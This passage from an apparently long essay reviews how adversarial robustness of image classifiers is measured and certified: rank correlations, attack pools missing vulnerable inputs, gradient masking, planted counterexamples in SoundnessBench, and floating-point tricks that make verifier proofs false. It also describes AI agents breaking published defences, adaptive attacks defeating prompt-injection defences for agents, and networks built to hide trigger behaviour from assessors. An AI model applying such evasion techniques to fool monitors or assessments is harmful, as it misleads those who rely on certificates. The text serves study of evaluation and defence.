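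Kim and colleagues measured robust accuracy with only ten steps of PGD, because running AutoAttack on all the networks would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. They computed the gap with both attacks on 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and the two results lay almost on a straight line for all but two networks. One of these two was trained to increase the distance to the class boundary directly, as were the two networks on which the logit margin failed. Such exceptions may therefore be concentrated in particular training methods.

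A further test used more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers, which the main experiment had left out. Margin measures and the size of the input gradient still correlated with the gap on all three datasets, but the path norm did not. Its τ fell from 0.35 on the 1,344 networks to 0.02 on the CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, although both groups were tested on the same kind of images.

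### Simpson's paradox

A correlation can disappear or change sign when we combine groups of networks, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a higher score should mean a more robust network, and we test three networks of each of two architectures.

| Architecture | Scores | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 42%, 41%, 40% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 52%, 51%, 50% |

Within each architecture, the score ranks every pair in the wrong order, so τ is −1. But it ranks all nine pairs of an A and a B correctly, so τ over all 15 pairs is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. With ten architectures arranged in the same way, τ would be 0.86, and the score would still misorder every pair of networks that share an architecture.

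Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, a study of ordinary generalization, which concerns the gap between training and test accuracy without an attacker. They trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures. They note that a measure based only on a network's depth, with networks of equal depth ranked at random, would reach an overall τ of 0.362 on their networks. To address this, they varied one training choice at a time, computed τ within each small group, and averaged the results. This lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

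Kim and colleagues used this average and added another, which fixes one choice and lets all the others vary. For architecture, the two methods divide the 1,344 networks differently:

- Varying only the architecture gives 448 groups of three networks, which agree on everything else.
- Fixing the architecture gives three groups of 448 networks, which may differ in everything else.

The methods can give quite different results. One measure, the logarithm of the product of the sizes of all the layers' weights, runs from roughly 50 to 100 for the smallest architecture and from 140 to 200 for a wider one, so differences in its value between the two mostly reflect the architecture. Its τ with the gap was 0.18 over all networks, 0.07 ± 0.44 when only the architecture varied, and 0.37 ± 0.03 with the architecture fixed.

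Kim and colleagues prefer to fix a choice because varying only one gives standard deviations so high that they obscure the trend. Some of that spread comes from the small groups, since three networks without ties can only give a τ of −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. But the spread also includes real failures, which an average over 448 networks hides. When only the number of attack steps varied, each group was a single pair, and the margin on attacked images had an average τ of 0.84, so it put about 92% of the pairs in the usual order and 8% in reverse. That trend is clear enough for understanding training, but we need to know about the 8% if the measure is to replace a proof.

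### Judging a measure by its worst result

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that averages are the wrong summary for this reason. They also studied ordinary generalization, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Their unit is an environment, a pair of training set-ups that differ in one respect, such as a depth of three layers against four. They trained each set-up ten times from different random starts, which gives 100 comparisons per environment, and discarded environments where the differences in generalization were too small to distinguish from noise. Then, for a measure C,

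error(e) = share of comparisons in environment e that C puts in the wrong order,

worst-case error = the largest error(e) over all environments e.

A measure that was always right in 19 environments and always wrong in a 20th would have an average error of 5% and a worst-case error of 100%.

All 24 measures tested had a worst-case error of 100%, meaning that each predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one environment. Some had done well on average. Most measures held up when the size of the training set changed, but many failed in most environments when the depth changed. One measure of flatness did well when the depth went from three to four but failed completely from four to five, which nobody would have guessed from its definition.

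The maximum is a strict standard because adding environments can raise it but never lower it. Even a measure that meets this standard has been shown to hold only in the environments tested. These results also concern ordinary generalization, so they don't show that robustness measures fail as badly. Kim and colleagues did not report worst cases, but their standard deviations suggest that many measures would do poorly.

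A certificate must hold in the worst case because a single adversarial example refutes it. A method's average reliability is little help to someone whose network is an exception. A sound verifier's proofs are just as valid on an unfamiliar network, so nobody first has to show that the network resembles earlier ones.

Rank correlation is particularly insensitive to a single bad failure. Take 100 networks and a measure that ranks them perfectly, then move the least robust network to the top of the measure's list. There are 4,950 pairs, and the move reverses the 99 that include this network, so

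τ = 1 − 2 × 99/4,950 = 0.96.

This τ is higher than any in Kim and colleagues' study, even though the network that the measure ranks first is the worst of the 100. With n networks, such a failure gives τ = 1 − 4/n. That is 0.6 for ten networks, an obvious drop, but 0.997 for 1,344. A larger study is therefore more likely to find such a failure, but its τ will show it less.

The example is contrived, but people do use robustness measures to choose networks. Picking the one with the highest score favours networks whose scores overestimate their robustness, even if such errors are rare.

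### Restricting the claim to one family

The defenders' best reply is that it could be enough to validate a measure for a restricted family of networks, such as one architecture with one training method, and to use it only there. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this in principle, since they hold that useful theories must have limited scope. When they looked at SVHN alone, they found some measures that were fairly reliable in 90% of environments.

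Boundary thickness measures how gradually a network's output changes between an image and an attacked copy. It barely correlated with the gap across all 1,344 networks, but correlated strongly among those that had standard adversarial training. The paper that proposed the measure had tested it only on such networks, so its result was correct for that family but misleading for others.

But narrowing the family can also weaken a correlation. Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis using only networks with a low loss on attacked training images, which excludes those with little robustness. The τ for a flatness measure computed on attacked images fell from 0.59 to 0.26. That measure had mostly been separating robust networks from fragile ones, which is little help to someone choosing between two robust networks. Correlations for two other measures strengthened, with τ going from −0.02 to −0.50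 for boundary thickness and from 0.35 to 0.63 for the path norm.

It is also hard to know how narrow the family of networks has to be. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet networks on several qualities, including resistance to attacks and to common corruptions such as JPEG compression. Across all the networks, the two kinds of resistance were not significantly correlated. The correlation was negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, not in those trained on a larger version, so even "convolutional networks" was too broad a family.

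Hesse and colleagues also reproduced an earlier study's finding that the two kinds of resistance are correlated. On a smaller pool of networks similar to that study's, the correlation was 0.65 and highly significant. Each result is correct for its own pool. An assessor would have to decide which pool a new network belongs to. The assessor could base that decision on the network's architecture or training data, but not on whether the measure works on it.

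### Other attacks, images and norms

Changing the attack can reorder networks too. Hesse and colleagues measured the robustness of 326 networks with FGSM and PGD, then again with AutoAttack, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.64. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced nearly all of those to an accuracy below 10%, so much of the disagreement is about the order of networks that are all fragile. Kim and colleagues' 30 networks from RobustBench are a better guide to networks built to be robust, and on them the two attacks gave closely matching gaps.

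*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models that control AI agents, ranking them by how well they resisted a set of attacks. A second ranking, made after adapting the attacks again for the same scenarios, had a correlation of 0.57 with the first. About one in ten random rankings would correlate with the first at least as strongly, so this is weak evidence that the order is stable.

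Even data from the attack itself can fail to distinguish networks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, adversarially trained two versions of a small network on pictures of clothing, each at a different radius, and recorded each step of PGD. The average loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar for both versions, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better.

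Resistance to small deliberate changes is a poor guide to performance on new kinds of images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that this resistance correlated best with stability across similar images, such as neighbouring video frames, and only weakly with accuracy on newly collected datasets. Its link with ordinary accuracy is no more dependable. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on familiar images has a linear relationship with accuracy on many new datasets, but not with ℓ∞ robustness. Networks with ordinary training have almost no ℓ∞ robustness, while several other training methods produce a useful amount.

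The most direct recent test concerns norms. Scionis and colleagues evaluated their 30 defended networks under four of them. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used ℓ0, which counts how many values change, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. They scored each network by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against radius, divided by the area for an imaginary network that matches the best of the group on every image. Their scores imply these Spearman correlations with the ℓ∞ ranking:

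| Networks | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 for CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| The 12 for CIFAR-10 trained only against ℓ∞ changes | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| All 10 for ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Across the full CIFAR-10 group, a network's rank under ℓ∞ barely predicts its rank under ℓ1 or ℓ2. The prediction improves among the 12 networks with ℓ∞ training, as the defenders would expect, but the best of these under ℓ∞ ranks only tenth under ℓ2. At the usual radii, that network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.5% for ℓ∞ changes and 9.1% for ℓ1 changes.

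The ImageNet correlations are much higher, but they come from only ten networks, which differ widely in robustness. Two rankings that agreed only on which five networks were better, and ordered each five at random, would still have an average correlation of 0.76. So high agreement in such a group doesn't show that a measure can be used to choose between two good networks.

Even within one norm, changing the radius can reorder networks considerably. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten radii. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

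For a safety assessment, how much robustness drops between norms may matter more than how the networks rank. On ten RobustBench networks, Talluri found that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞. Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. The size of the drop depends on which radii are treated as equivalent across norms, and there is no natural choice. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes is also limited in scope, but its threat model defines that limit, and geometry gives a smaller guarantee for other norms. No change to a single value can exceed the total ℓ1 change, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 also covers every ℓ1 change up to 8/255. That is a tiny fraction of the ℓ1 radius of 12 that Scionis and colleagues used, but the guarantee holds for every network with such a proof, whereas a correlation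 with ℓ∞ robustness supports no comparable inference.

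## Vulnerable networks on which every attack tried fails

An input is vulnerable if it has an adversarial example within ε. The chance that five attacks all miss a vulnerable input depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones. If each attack misses 10% of vulnerable inputs and their misses are independent, all five miss a randomly chosen vulnerable input with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all miss the same 10%, the probability is 1 in 10, and four of the attacks add nothing.

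Even a small overlap in what the attacks miss makes the lower figure far too low. Suppose all the attacks miss the same 1% of vulnerable inputs, and each independently misses about 9.1% of the rest. Each attack still misses 10% overall, but the pool misses just over 1%, about a thousand times as many as under independence. Adding more attacks of the same kind would barely lower this rate. The individual miss rates don't reveal the overlap, because they are 10% in all three cases.

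Researchers can sometimes measure how much attacks' misses overlap once a stronger attack is available. In Croce and Hein's tests, pooling AutoAttack's four attacks lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.28% to 18.50%. The network uses k-Winners-Take-All units, which keep only the largest outputs in a layer and set the rest to zero. In April 2026, the leaderboard RobustBench listed its accuracy under attack as 7.40%, after further runs of APGD-CE and Square Attack. If the network is robust on those 7.40% of images, it is vulnerable on the other 71.88% that it classified correctly, and AutoAttack's four attacks missed 18%, 35%, 45% and 100% of these vulnerable images. If the misses had been independent, all four attacks would have missed the same 2.8% of the vulnerable images, but they actually missed 15.4%.

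### Attacks that follow the same gradients

PGD, the CW attack, DeepFool, FAB and both versions of APGD all follow gradients of the network's output. They differ mainly in the loss and in how they choose their steps. If an attack fails because of its loss, changing the loss solves the problem. Croce and Hein list a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and none under targeted APGD-DLR. But if the network's output is flat around an image, or slopes away from the nearest adversarial example, every attack that follows the slope fails for the same reason. Random restarts help only if some start where the gradients are useful.

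*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence can cause this, with a remedy for each:

- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead, as Weng and colleagues later did for CLEVER.
- A defence that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
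- A very long chain of computations makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker restates the problem in other variables, for which the gradients behave better.

Each remedy requires the attacker to know what is wrong, which is harder when the network learned the masking during training rather than having it designed in. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks. The loss rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so an attack that took one large step landed beyond the peak.

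Gomes also tested a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation at a radius of 8/255. Accuracy was 76.0% under FGSM, which takes a single step, 73.5% under PGD, and 73.0% under SPSA, which has access only to the network's outputs. An evaluator who ran only these three attacks would have seen results within three points of each other, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.0%. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing outputs at nearby points, so a misleading gradient can make it fail too.

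*Obfuscated Gradients* advises suspicion of a network's apparent robustness if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if an attack still fails when it may change the image without limit. Adversarial Interpolation showed the last sign, keeping 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD, even though such an attack could turn every image plain grey. But these signs appear when attacks fail across much of a network, so a network with useful gradients nearly everywhere and a few tiny regions of wrong answers would probably show none of them.

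### How published defences fell

*Obfuscated Gradients* re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had argued, but not proved, that the defences resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. When each of these was tested on its own, new attacks cut the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%.

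Later designers knew about this and tried to attack their own defences adaptively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) still reports breaking 13 such defences. Those 13 were chosen as illustrations, so they do not give a failure rate. The nine from 2018 come closer to giving one, since they covered nearly all the accepted papers of their kind.

Most of the errors that AutoAttack exposed in the same year were modest, but one MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein also tested six networks that make random choices, three of them at two perturbation radii. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 percentage points.

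This record is mainly evidence about designers' own evaluations of new ideas, which are often weaker than a good pool of attacks. But each of these defences once withstood every attack tried on it, at least on many images, and breaking them usually required no new kind of mathematics.

### Evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a defence with random internal states. It tests the defence with the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, along with PGD, Square Attack, images prepared against another network, and random noise. Some evaluations are still weaker because attacks require so much computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images and cuts the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. It acknowledges that the attack misses some borderline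 images as a result.

Old attacks still succeed outside the standard benchmarks. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran PGD on publicly available image models and found that the altered images also misled commercial AI systems whose weights they could not see. They describe making these systems robust to altered images as a problem that is still largely unsolved.

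The bigger change is that language-model agents now write some of the adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks* had concluded that this work could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents 51 implementations of published defences and counted one as broken if its accuracy fell below half the original. The best agent got 31 of the defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. It never worked out how to repair gradients that pointed the wrong way. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 37% of the published defences, and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

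Defences for language models show the same pattern as the image defences of 2018. *AutoDojo* (2026) examines five defences meant to stop AI agents from obeying instructions hidden in the material they read. All five kept a fixed set of attacks close to zero success, but an automated attacker that adapted to each defence succeeded against four of them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) still described expert humans as routinely better than automated attacks on language models. A few months later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

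Automated attackers also succeed on some, but not all, of the same inputs. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, used three language models as attackers and found that together they produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone. The ratio would have been 1 if all three had succeeded on the same inputs, and 3 if they had been equally successful with no inputs in common. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the pool was allowed three times as many.

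When an automated attacker fails, the evaluator must decide whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo's attacker did little better than the original attacks in one setting. The paper leaves that result out of its adaptive tests, on the ground that the attack put too little pressure on the defence. This cautious reading follows the rule that a failed attack gives no bound.

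### Counterexamples planted out of reach

In all these cases, somebody eventually found an attack that worked. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on networks built to have known adversarial examples, so researchers can tell when every attack has missed them. In the 2023 verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every case in one benchmark, and no competitor could find a counterexample. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound. A benchmark with known counterexamples would have exposed the error at once.

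Zhou and colleagues made each network as follows.

1. Draw 20 random inputs, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, and assign each to one of two classes at random.
2. For ten of them, draw a random change that moves every number by between 98% and 100% of ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. The changed input is the planned counterexample.
3. Train the network on two objectives at once. One is to give the planned counterexamples the wrong class. The other is ordinary robustness, through adversarial training on all 20 inputs.
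4. Attack the finished network, and keep a planted counterexample only if no attack finds any counterexample for that input.

The two objectives conflict because the first creates the kind of error that adversarial training tries to remove. Two design choices reconcile them. The first objective requires the wrong class to win by only 0.01, because a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. The network also trains on the changes from the last 300 rounds, not just the latest attack, so that it stays resistant to earlier attacks.

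To check that the counterexamples were hidden, Zhou and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and then AutoAttack. Of the 260 planned counterexamples, 206 stayed hidden, spread over 26 networks of nine architectures, including convolutional networks and small transformers. At least seven stayed hidden in each of 22 networks. In two networks examined more closely, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the planted counterexample. The regions of wrong answers are therefore extremely thin in at least one direction.

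Three verifiers reported proofs for inputs with known counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its mean. α,β-CROWN gave ten false proofs in one of its two settings. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, on transformers and on a network with a smooth activation function. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, though neither could run on the transformers.

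The two tools that failed on average pooling did so because both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library that wrongly treated the patches as never overlapping or leaving gaps. Its developers have since fixed the error. Verifiers can therefore agree because they share code, just as attacks can agree because they share gradients. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the link to an outside solver.

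A "hidden" counterexample is one that the attacks run by Zhou and colleagues missed. On one network, the PGD search inside α,β-CROWN found between 56% and 67% of the counterexamples, depending on the random seed, although a PGD search with 1,000 restarts had missed them all. Verifiers also found some counterexamples on other networks by splitting the input region into pieces, but most of the 206 were not found by any tool within the limit of 100 seconds.

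SoundnessBench shows that a network can pass a very thorough pool of attacks on an input and still be vulnerable there. It does not measure how often this happens by accident. Each network learned only 20 random inputs, and the researchers worked hard to produce the result. When they used only the latest change, as in standard adversarial training, instead of changes from the past 300 rounds, no planted counterexample stayed hidden in any of the 20 networks they trained. This is mild evidence that ordinary training seldom leaves hidden vulnerabilities, though it concerns counterexamples at chosen points and not ones that arise elsewhere.

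Each network also has ten inputs without a planted counterexample, and attacks found no counterexamples for any of them. On the networks with four hidden layers, one version of NeuralSAT proved 85% of these inputs robust, so at most 15% can have hidden counterexamples that arose by accident. On most of the other architectures, the verifiers proved less than half of the inputs robust, so this upper limit is above 50%.

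The frequency of such accidents matters less if a developer wants to pass an assessment and keep a secret way of changing the network's answers, because that developer could try the same training method on purpose. Nobody has shown that the method works on large image classifiers, but if it did, an assessor who relies on attacks would have little chance of noticing.

### Training for a high score

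A correlation describes the networks that someone measured. New networks trained for a high score can achieve it for reasons that did not affect scores in the original group.

Song and colleagues propose in *RDI* that developers build their score into training, to make networks robust without the computation that adversarial training requires. They found that almost all their adversarially trained networks had a higher RDI than the ordinary versions. This shows that training for robustness raises RDI, but the proposal works only if raising RDI also makes a network robust.

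The one-dimensional example used earlier for RDI shows how the reverse can fail. Network A computes A(x) = x, the class depends on the sign, and the test inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 give an RDI of 0.67. Now cap the output between −1 and 1, which two ReLU units can do:

C(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The features at the four inputs become −1, −1, 1 and 1. Each group collapses to a point, so IntraD is 0 and RDI reaches its maximum of 1. But C(x) has the same sign as x everywhere, so no decision changes and every d* stays the same. Capping network B, the one with the narrow notch, also gives it an RDI of 1, but it remains breakable at a radius of 0.1. Training that rewards RDI could tighten the clusters in this way, because that is easier than moving the class boundaries.

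Gomes's results are for real CIFAR-10 networks trained on three different signals: resistance to PGD, resistance to the one-step attack FGSM, and a penalty, computed without any attack, on how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the input. All the attacks in the table have a radius of 8/255.

| Training signal | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
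| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM at 8/255, one run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM at 8/255, another run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity penalty, strongest setting | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The sensitivity penalty produced some real robustness, but much less than PGD training did at a similar ordinary accuracy. Training against FGSM sometimes worked and sometimes failed completely, even with the same radius. The network in the fourth row did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, but had no robustness. Among networks without masked gradients, Gomes found that accuracy under FGSM correlated with accuracy under AutoAttack. The correlation failed for the networks that had learned to defeat FGSM, and someone choosing a network by its accuracy under FGSM would pick one of these. Gomes notes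 that others have compared this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Designers can also exert this kind of pressure by hand. If they keep whichever change raises accuracy under AutoAttack, they will sometimes keep one that only makes AutoAttack weaker. RobustBench acknowledges that new defences may become overadapted to AutoAttack, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. We can check for this in four entries on its lists, because each adds a component to a network that is also listed without it. The component is either MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, or a neural ODE, a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

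| Added component | Original network, best known figure | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the component appeared to improve accuracy by one to five points under AutoAttack. Attacks adapted to the component then brought accuracy below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the attackers replaced the component's gradient with an approximation. For the neural ODE, they also used adversarial examples prepared on the original network. Ranked by AutoAttack alone, the first entry would top the CIFAR-10 list.

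### How adversarial training has held up

Defenders of attack-based measures can reasonably reply that adversarial training also optimizes a network against an attack, and much of the robustness it produced has survived stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. AutoAttack lowered this to 44.04% in 2020, and RobustBench still listed that as the best known figure in April 2026. The network therefore lost three points, while other defences of its time lost nearly all of their robust accuracy.

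The rest of the CIFAR-10 list supports the reply. The full list covers 98 defended networks, most of them adversarially trained. For 82, the best known robust accuracy equals AutoAttack's figure, and for another 12 it is lower by at most 0.37 points. The gap is larger only for the k-Winners-Take-All network and the three CIFAR-10 networks with added components. Both figures are 73.71% for the leading network. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack, listed on RobustBench as MALT, lowered the leading network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

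The reply works best for adversarial training that uses many attack steps from random starting points. A network can do well in adversarial training either by resisting the changes that the attack finds or by making the attack fail to find them. Making the attack fail is easy when it takes a single step, as the FGSM results show, but much harder when it takes many steps from random starting points. RDI offers no such protection, because its calculation never tests an altered input. Even many-step training is not always enough when designers change the method. For Adversarial Interpolation, a variant of adversarial training, Croce and Hein found an accuracy of 36.45%, compared with a reported 68.7%.

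The 82 matching figures also do not show that 82 networks survived a determined adaptive attack, because for many of them, perhaps nobody has published a serious attempt beyond AutoAttack. The only listed network with a proven figure, a small one trained for verification, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified, so AutoAttack overstates its robust accuracy by at most 0.40 points. No such proof exists for the leading network. If it contained thin regions of wrong answers like those in SoundnessBench, RobustBench would still list it at 73.71%.

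## What a proof of robustness leaves unproved

A proof can rule out thin regions of wrong answers that attacks miss, like those in SoundnessBench. The case against relying on certificates rests on two points. The proof is about a mathematical function, while operators run a program that only approximates it, and people may think a certificate guarantees more than the proof shows.

### Proofs about real numbers

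Most verifiers treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of binary digits, and they round the results of most operations. In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, the representable numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The order of addition then matters:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

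A single unit in a network may add up thousands of terms, in an order that can vary with the software library, the processor and the number of images in a batch. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change the answer when the margin is close to zero.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show that rounding leads to false certificates. They used MIPVerify, the solver Marro and Lombardi used to compute exact distances, on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network.

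1. Take a test image that MIPVerify proves robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that gives the smallest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Make tiny random changes to the resulting image, without leaving the allowed set, until rounding pushes the computed margin below zero.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the network in the PyTorch software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof. With the fastest method, which has the largest rounding errors, they found one in 32 of 64 cases. These rates don't apply to ordinary images, because they deliberately placed the darkened ones at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove.

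Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 would not guarantee a fix, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors. Looser bounds give a verifier some protection against false certificates. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it issued no false certificates for those. It did issue false certificates for a network whose weights the researchers had chosen to produce them.

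*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a certificate's reliability depends heavily on whether someone has tampered with the network's weights. Murray tested an existing, formally verified certifier that compares the margin with a Lipschitz bound and computes in exact fractions. On three untampered networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm, a PGD search found no ordinary image file that contradicted a certificate.

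Murray then added a million to the value of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers leave few digits to represent the values that decide the class. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total, and the search may have missed more.

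### Networks that react to the computer they run on

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness that people often confuse. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers guard against error by rounding their own calculations outwards, but this ensures only theoretical soundness.

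To show the difference, they added a small detector to an MNIST network. It computes

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, with 512 ones.

The sum is 512 when the computer adds from left to right. If it starts with 2⁵³ instead, rounding removes each 1 in turn and the sum is 0. A zero activates a hidden part of the network that makes its answers wrong. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic from left to right gets exactly 512, so it never checks the case where the sum is 0.

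Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, a component of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. All ten configurations missed this detector and a second one that responds to a precision other than the verifier's. A network with the second detector had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

None of the eight computing environments tested triggered the 512-term detector, so it demonstrates a gap in the proofs more than a practical attack. A version slightly easier to trigger did work on one graphics processor, and six of the ten verifier configurations missed it. Another detector, which all the verifiers caught, shows that changing the batch size can be enough to change the order of addition. On the same processor and software, the network's accuracy was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

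Judging by Murray's search, rounding probably poses little risk when a developer certifies an honestly trained network. But an assessor who receives a network from a supplier can't assume it was trained honestly, and a proof about real-number arithmetic may miss what the supplier wants to hide.

### Accounting for rounding

Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin. The original certifier accepts an image if its margin over every other class is larger than L · ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The new one requires

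margin > L · ε + D,

where D limits how much rounding can affect the comparison, both at the image itself and anywhere within ε of it. If the margin is 2 and L · ε is 1.5, the image passes with a D of 0.1 and fails with a D of 0.6. Tampering that magnifies rounding errors also raises D, and on the three sabotaged networks the new certifier certified nothing at the usual radii.

On networks that weren't built to fool a verifier, accounting for rounding lowers the certified share of images by varying amounts. On MNIST the share, which includes misclassified images, fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 32.95%. Checking an image takes a few milliseconds. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knows of for networks of this size, proved almost nothing on four of five networks when it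 accounted for 32-bit rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that still assume real arithmetic, so most of the strongest verification results depend on that assumption.

Jia and Rinard suggest another way to close the gap, which is to restrict weights and unit outputs to coarse steps so that rounding the result removes every numerical error. Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier would need a fixed environment and would have to follow its exact precision, rounding and order of addition, though they offer no finished solution. Allowing for every possible order would be a much harder problem, which they suspect is NP-hard.

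### When the verifier is wrong

Rounding aside, verifiers are large programs with ordinary bugs. *DelBugV* (2023), a paper on tracing such bugs, notes that they can make a theoretically sound method return incorrect results. Marabou's false proofs in the 2023 competition show how hard these bugs are to notice. They occurred on a benchmark of vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that Marabou computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, which could report that no solution existed on problems where the developers expected counterexamples.

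The α,β-CROWN team discovered the error behind Marabou's 100% success rate. The competition's own checks would have missed the false proofs because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, no participant had found a counterexample.

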